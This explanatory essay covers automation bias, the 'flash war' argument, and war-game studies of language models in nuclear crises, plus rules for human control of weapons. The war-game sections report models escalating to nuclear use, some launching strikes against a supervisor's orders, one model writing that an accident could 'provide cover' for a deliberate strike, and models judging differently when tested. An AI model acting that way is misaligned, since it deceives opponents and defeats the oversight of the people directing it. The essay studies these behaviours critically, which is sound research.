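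Professional pilots did no better in a related experiment. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. A false message reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. This is also a worry for investigators, because an operator may sincerely say they checked a machine's claim against evidence that did not exist.

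These experiments do not show that people would do better without machines. The students could manage alone because reading a few gauges is easy. An intelligence analyst with thousands of intercepted messages cannot easily read them all, and may miss a real threat without software to search them.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment that came closer to a military decision. People briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then identified a target and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. No lives were at stake, and the participants were students and members of the public, so trained soldiers might have behaved differently.

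Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret. Keating cites a report in the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, and approved strikes with little checking although it was known to be wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Even if the report is right, it does not isolate the effect of trusting a machine, because commanders' orders to work fast may also have contributed to the lack of checking.

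### Chatbots and surrendered judgement

A chatbot can supply a whole argument, unlike a gauge or warning light, which gives only a brief output. Defense One (2026) reported on research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, into "cognitive surrender", the researchers' term for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave reasoning problems to 1,372 people across three experiments. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

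In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even when the chatbot led them into mistakes. This suggests that many users did not know when it was wrong, which is a simpler explanation than the one in Defense One's summary, that users relied on the chatbot even when they knew it was wrong.

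These figures help explain why an organisation might keep a tool that sometimes misleads its staff. If the gains and losses stayed the same, a chatbot that was right more than about 38 per cent of the time would raise people's average score. But an average counts every mistake equally, even though a false statement about a ship's cargo can do more harm than hundreds of good summaries can offset.

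Defense One also mentions a Princeton paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about sequences of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to give examples that fitted the rule a person had in mind, and people became more confident without getting closer to the correct rule. Those who received examples chosen without regard to their guesses found the rule about five times as often.

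Something similar could happen to an analyst who already suspects a ship. If the analyst asks a chatbot whether a list of industrial parts is consistent with a nuclear programme, the chatbot can probably find a reason to say yes, because much of the equipment in such a programme also has civilian uses. Nobody has published the analyst's question, so this is only a possible explanation of the 2026 error.

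### Distrust and expertise

People also ignore machines that are right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They were less forgiving of the model than of a person who made the same mistakes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had feared that repeated false alarms would have a similar effect on American warning officers.

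Experts can be especially reluctant to take a machine's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image, so they in effect counted the same evidence twice.

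Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both overtrust and distrust of automation. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent.

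The people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a great deal. A short course might therefore move an officer from distrust to overtrust, but the experiment cannot show this because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge. It also tested the general public rather than officers, who have more practice at such tasks and more reason to take them seriously.

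Several of CNN's sources believed that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a survey of 5,002 civilian workers who use AI. The youngest workers were more sceptical, and a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of other employees. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether people could spot errors. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a more senior person will always read a report more sceptically than the person who passed it up.

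### Training, time and displayed uncertainty

Training people about automation bias has had mixed results. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues, 2000) found that it reduced students' errors of commission but not their errors of omission. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and colleagues, 2001) found that neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify the computer's information had any measurable effect on professional aircrews.

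Letting trainees experience a failure seems more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment was small, but its result supports the British inquiry's concern that Patriot crews had practised on threats but never on false alarms.

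In both studies of crews, two people working together were about as likely to be misled as one person alone. They saw the same display and could influence each other. If reviewers judged independently and each let through 65 per cent of a machine's errors, as in the students' experiment, two would let through about 42 per cent and three about 27 per cent. A second reviewer probably needs to examine the original evidence before seeing the machine's conclusion to provide anything close to an independent check.

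Making people answer for their decisions has worked better. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors than students who did not expect to explain themselves. An organisation could lose this benefit by holding analysts responsible only for how quickly they produce reports.

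Extra time helps only if people use it to check. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit lowered people's scores, and a correct chatbot made up for some of the loss. A faulty chatbot reduced accuracy whether or not people were in a hurry. In their third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but the faulty chatbot still misled people. An analyst rarely gets feedback that quickly, and may never learn what a ship was carrying.

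Machines can also help by showing the uncertainty in their advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 flight instructors fly a simulator in icy conditions with a computer that advised them how to respond to ice. Half of them could also see the computer's confidence level, which was updated continuously. These pilots stalled less often than the others and were more likely to switch to another response when their first one did not work.

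This works only if the machine displays lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Petrov's console gave a false alarm its highest reliability grade. Chatbots can also state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Even if a chatbot accurately expressed doubt about a cargo, that would help little if an analyst then used AI to turn its answer into a standard report and the rewrite left out the doubt.

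## War games and simulations of machines in a crisis

As far as anyone knows, no war has begun between autonomous weapons. In all the false alarms and shootdowns described so far, people on the other side decided whether and how to respond. Some researchers worry about a crisis in which machines make those decisions too. They have no real case to study, so they rely on argument, an analogy with the stock market, and war games, the latest of which have chatbots playing heads of state.

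### Escalation at machine speed

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls the danger "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018). Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Suppose two rivals deploy armed drones close to each other during a crisis. Each programs its drones to shoot back without human approval, because a drone that waits may not survive. Then one drone's sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Altmann and Sauer give this example, which resembles the signal that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. The drone fires. The other side's drones detect a real attack and fire back, too quickly for a hotline call to prevent it, and the fighting spreads before any officer has understood the first shot.

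Testing is unlikely to rule out unintended escalation. A country can test its own weapons against each other but not against its rival's, because the rival keeps its software secret. Two systems that each work as designed may therefore interact in ways that neither designer has seen.

Michael Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), focuses more on the effect on people. A government that expects to lose a war within minutes has a reason to strike first or give its machines more freedom, even if no machine has yet made a mistake. James Johnson, in a 2020 article, extends the worry to software that only advises, which he argues would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if it replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

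The argument about testing is hard to rebut, but the claim that a skirmish would lead to war is weaker. Drones can destroy each other in seconds, but leaders would still decide whether to mobilise an army, and they could stop, as governments did after the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003. However, they would be deciding after real losses, and each side might have genuine records indicating that the other had attacked first.

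### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre and others compare flash war to the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The times below are in New York time.

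- **14:32.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **14:41.** High-frequency traders, whose computers had been buying many of these contracts, began to sell them too. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in the next four and a half minutes.
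- **14:45:13 to 14:45:27.** The high-frequency traders' computers traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than before.
- **14:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds.
- **14:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The selling program sped up when volume rose, and the high-frequency traders raised the volume by trading with each other. No computer had to malfunction. The cause remains disputed, since American prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he meant to cancel. Whatever the cause, automated traders made the fall much faster than people could follow.

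The five-second pause worked because every E-Mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop all the traders at once. Scharre acknowledges that war has no such authority. A government can build a pause into its own weapons, but it may lose them if the enemy's keep firing. A one-sided pause can also fail. In 2003, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby as a pause, but an order to bring them to ready caused a launch.

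Much of the damage to the market could also be undone, unlike the sinking of a ship. Many shares kept trading at absurd prices for some minutes after the pause, but the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Falling prices also eventually attract buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas losses in battle tend to bring demands for revenge.

In other ways the comparison makes war look faster than it is. Trading programs deal with each other all day and their orders take a fraction of a second, whereas weapons have to be within range of each other, their missiles take time to arrive, and they run out of ammunition. The crash is good evidence that machines working as intended can produce a result nobody wanted, but weak evidence of how often armed machines would do so.

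### RAND's game with "thinking machines"

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which human players commanded autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players could choose how much autonomy to give the systems, and they used that choice to show resolve. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

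Together, these two findings suggest a danger that the drone example leaves out. A commander may switch a fleet to a more autonomous setting as a warning, much as a government might send an aircraft carrier. Unlike sending a carrier, this removes the people who could have stopped a mistaken shot. The rival may not notice the change, and then the commander has taken on that risk without sending any warning.

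Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a machine might mistake a ship turning away to show restraint for one manoeuvring to attack.

One game can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely that route is. With different players, the same scenario might have ended without escalation. Designers also have to decide how the imaginary weapons behave, so a game may escalate partly because its rules make the machines act fast and leave little room for error. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

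For *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Comparing groups in this way can separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of a particular group's personalities. However, it tests how people respond to a rival's machines, not how two sets of machines respond to each other.

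### The first games with language models

Language models made it easy to simulate a crisis many times without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, each control eight invented nations. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times, with 14 turns per game. Another model described the consequences of each turn. The researchers scored every action by severity, with scores rising steeply towards nuclear use.

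*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a study in which all five models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, sometimes suddenly. A policy brief on the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called this behaviour "difficult-to-predict".

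Max Lamparth and colleagues then compared language models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). More than 200 national security experts and the models played the same game about a crisis between the United States and China, recommending first rules of engagement and then a response to an incident. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were more aggressive in some choices, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, a serious flaw in a tool meant to imitate people.

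The models in both studies are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar dangers in twelve newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The dangers remained in models with stronger reasoning.

### Payne's tournament of 2026

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the most detailed of these studies. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had a larger army and 347 warheads.

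Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The action did not have to match the announcement. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, with "limited nuclear use" at 450, but showed the models only the descriptions.

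The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory, which stood for advantage in general, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game at once. Otherwise, the player who was ahead at the end won. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were given in advance, but half of these games ended in an outright win well before the deadline.

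Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at or above 125, the level of nuclear signalling, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear war |
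|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% of games | 14%, both times by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% of games | 7%, once by choice |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The only exception seems to have been GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions.

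Deadlines made the biggest difference to GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost every game against another model and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games, compared with all of its games when there was a deadline. In a contest for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn and ordered a tactical strike because the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Payne suggests that safety training had given the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a firm prohibition, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

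Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. Most of those actions were signals or threats, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the figure as the response to nuclear use. After nuclear use, the rate was 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent in his appendix. The appendix counts 28 cases, so a single case could account for the difference.

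### Accidents and the rules of the game

Two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament happened only because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both choices into attacks on cities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make things worse and that there were 46 of them. It also criticises Payne for including the accidental moves in charts of the models' behaviour. In one place Payne does write that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000", which contradicts his account of the two accidents.

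The post is right about the full-scale wars, but accidents explain much less of the tactical nuclear use. The models often gave written reasons for using tactical weapons, so they crossed that threshold deliberately.

The post also objects to the figure of 95 per cent, which counts whole games. Measured by individual actions, even the most aggressive model used tactical or heavier nuclear weapons at most 11 per cent of the time. Both figures can be correct, because an average game had about 16 turns, or 32 moves by the two players together. If each move had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 97 per cent of games would include at least one. The figure for games is more relevant to the danger of a long crisis, while the figure for moves better shows what a model usually recommends.

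The rules also rewarded escalation. A player who was behind could recover only by escalating further than the opponent, and conceding would usually lose more ground. Nuclear attacks destroyed military forces, but the game had no separate penalty for killing civilians. The outcome counted as mutual destruction only if both players launched all-out attacks on the same turn. Payne finds it remarkable and "somewhat alarming" that no model made a concession. The scoring may explain this more simply than anything in the models' training.

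Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and a statement that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched its only deliberate all-out attack in this scenario, on the fourth turn. Claude, given the same warning in another game, noticed that the intelligence was only moderately reliable. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. Its caution resembled Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, but Claude was also trying to win territory.

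Payne anticipates the objection that he primed the models with Cold War history. He answers that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot have determined the outcome. This is a good reply to the claim that the prompts explain everything, but a weaker one to the claim that they explain what the models had in common, which was frequent nuclear use and no concessions. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

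Payne also writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He considers the games useful for studying strategic reasoning if researchers check where the models differ from people. According to TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, he stressed that the study does not prove current systems are dangerous.

### One model in three tests

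Payne published his code and results, so others can repeat the tournament. Two studies from August 2026 also included GPT-5.2. They offer only a partial check because they asked it different questions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, which covered nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In a crisis, the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

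Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies.

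Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single move in a board game. Only the player had nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and scenario 30 times. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine played the game.

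| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice crises (Jensen and colleagues) | under 2% of answers |
| Long games without a deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Long games with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of games |
| Board game with no possible retaliation (Touchent) | 93–100% of runs |

These percentages do not measure the same thing, since a game contains many moves and repetition alone can turn a low rate per move into a high rate per game. If a model used nuclear weapons on 1.9 per cent of its moves, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found for any model, nearly half of its 32-move games would include a strike. But repetition cannot explain Touchent's result, which came from single moves. The tests also differed in what the model could gain by launching and in whether anyone could retaliate, so none of these numbers is a general rate at which GPT-5.2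 would recommend a nuclear strike.

The wording had large effects even within one study. When Touchent's player was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the rate was 93 per cent when the model was told to reason only in English and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to their victims. The effect did not appear in five of the nine models, which launched in most runs in every language.

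Jensen and colleagues ran each crisis prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and found that all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, a disagreement that an officer who asked only once would not see.

The options offered also affect the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the crisis answers. Most of their alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions, for example diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. The researchers expected criticism of the format, and reply that fixed options let them change one thing at a time and compare many answers, and that they did not intend the test to imitate real use. They have no human answers to the same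 questions, so the study cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than experts.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. If this holds for crisis games, a model's rate of nuclear use in a test, whether low or high, would not reliably predict what it would advise in a real headquarters.

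### Misperception and choice

The flash war argument is about misperception, in which a machine mistakes something harmless for an attack and fires. Most of the language-model studies instead test what a model chooses to do. In Touchent's game, the model has all the relevant information and decides whether to launch anyway. The multiple-choice scenarios leave some facts uncertain, but they do not test whether the model notices a faulty radar track. Restraint does not imply accurate identification, or the reverse, so a model that is very restrained in these studies might still misidentify an airliner.

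The accidents in Payne's tournament resemble a mistaken shot by an autonomous weapon, and they show what can happen when the other side has to interpret one. In theory, the player who had the accident could admit it, as a government might over a hotline, but some players gave reasons not to. Claude wrote in one game that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent did not know it was unintended. Gemini wrote of exploiting the impression that it was reckless. The games rewarded the player who pushed harder, but a real government in a crisis might also be tempted to use an accident this way.

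Some misperceptions in the tournament did not come from its rules. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Under a deadline, however, Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller attack, which an accident then enlarged. After earlier empty threats, Gemini discounted a serious one, which is the opposite of reacting to a false alarm.

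This is little evidence about the machines in the earlier cases, because neither Patriot's software nor the Soviet satellites had to weigh a rival's reputation or decide what a territory was worth. To learn how often such systems make mistakes, engineers have to test them on realistic sensor data, including data from an opponent's weapons if they can get it, rather than rely on how a chatbot behaves when it plays a president.

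The studies are more relevant to software that drafts options or summarises intelligence, as a chatbot did before the planned boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. That would depend on the officers who read the suggestions, and neither the tournament nor the two later tests included any officers. An experienced officer might reject a reckless option at once, but under time pressure might choose the least reckless of several options that should not have been offered.

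## Rules and proposals for keeping humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons. But people were already in control during every false alarm described so far, and most of these promises cover only the decision to fire. The errors happened earlier, in sensors, computers and the reports that officers passed to their superiors. Governments have written more detailed rules for conventional autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty on them. An agreement to share launch data would probably have helped more in 1995 than any of these rules.

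### Promises about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's summary of the meeting made the same point. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) describes the statement as a first for the two countries, but notes that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

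The statement covers only the decision. A government could honour it and still let software detect an attack, judge its size and recommend a response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes a stronger agreement, under which AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, but that would also allow software to do those earlier steps.

The Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, gives the positions of seven nuclear states, but not those of Israel or North Korea.

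| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the nuclear field, with oversight by top leaders |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | Human control of all relevant weapon systems, with people ultimately responsible |
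| United Kingdom | AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | Statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons |

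The American, British and French wording is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, because "informing" a decision could include early warning. Congress used narrower language in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, where it declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That principle protects against a machine launching missiles without an order, but not against a false warning that leads a president to order a launch.

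Even keeping the broader promise would not rule out mistakes. Duty officers helped inform decisions in 1979, 1980 and 1983, as did a radar crew in 1995. An officer who reads out a chatbot's summary of sensor data is also a human in the loop. A rule would have to be more specific to guard against the errors described earlier. It could require, for example, that the officer see the sensor data as well as the machine's conclusion, and have the authority to reject that conclusion.

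No such rule exists between the major nuclear powers. According to the Arms Control Association, they have not agreed on definitions and are not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. Su and colleagues also find it largely unclear what governments mean by human control. Russia objects to putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it has no clear legal definition. The objection is fair, but it also lets Russia avoid accepting a more precise phrase.

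Russia and Pakistan gave their views in reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239, which covers military AI in general. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called for continued human control, but it is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

AI Frontiers expects political leaders to keep nuclear decisions for themselves whatever the law requires, and points out that there are no data from nuclear wars to train a machine on. If that is right, the promises mostly forbid something leaders do not want to do anyway. Leaders are more eager to use AI for the work that comes before a decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as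 saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help to analyse large streams of data.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers, followed by technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. However, one country cannot easily inspect another's command software, and Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists verification among the challenges governments must recognise. A state might still build firebreaks for its own protection, since it would suffer from its own mistaken launch too.

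At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on conventional autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its original aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions.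 Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks do not need this senior review if an operator supervises them. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exception. Such weapons make sense against a missile salvo, but they are also the kind with the longest record of mistakes. The American crews that fired on the wrong aircraft in 1988 and 2003 were using air-defence systems of this kind.

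The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. It also describes a gap in the rules for semi-autonomous weapons. If a commander sends drones against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

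The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 directs the department to become "AI-first", treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, and calls for contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. In February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers cannot set limits, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons becomes more important, but the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

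In June 2026, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security describes a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced the result.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 proposal in Congress to spell out what human judgement requires. A Senate committee approved it, but that did not by itself make it law. Under the proposal, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The data tapes from the USS Vincennes showed that the Iranian airliner had been climbing, and a government that could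 quickly release similar evidence after a mistaken shot might find it easier to persuade another state that the mistake was honest.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed services. Voice of America's Ukrainian service reported that a four-star officer will lead it, with powers similar to those of a military service. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. Each service will set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is expected to be fully working in October 2027, according to a Kommersant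 report citing The Wall Street Journal. It is separate from the smaller body of the same name that U.S. Southern Command set up in April.

A larger command for autonomous weapons could make mistakes more likely by putting more of these weapons into use, but it could also make the weapons safer. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* said that a congressional committee had wanted such a command to provide "guardrails" as well as new powers, including for testing. A permanent command might also keep operators in their jobs long enough to become good at them, which the Army had not managed with its Patriot crews. The net effect will depend largely on whether the command's testers can delay a weapon that its buyers want quickly.

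### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the kinds of target they may attack and the area, duration and scale of their use.

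In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats weakened the draft on the last day of a round of talks, according to the Ukrainian site Glavcom, which cites The Washington Post and its unnamed sources. Over about 15 hours, they removed requirements that AI systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. The meetings were closed, so outsiders cannot easily check this account.

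The convention's review conference then ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, an expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

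The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In October, however, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to A News. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that a majority of the convention's members (at least 65) could call a negotiating conference open to every country. That might produce a treaty sooner, but probably without several of the countries most likely to use the weapons. Campaigners can reply that a treaty may influence even states that refuse to join, as the ban on anti-personnel landmines arguably has.

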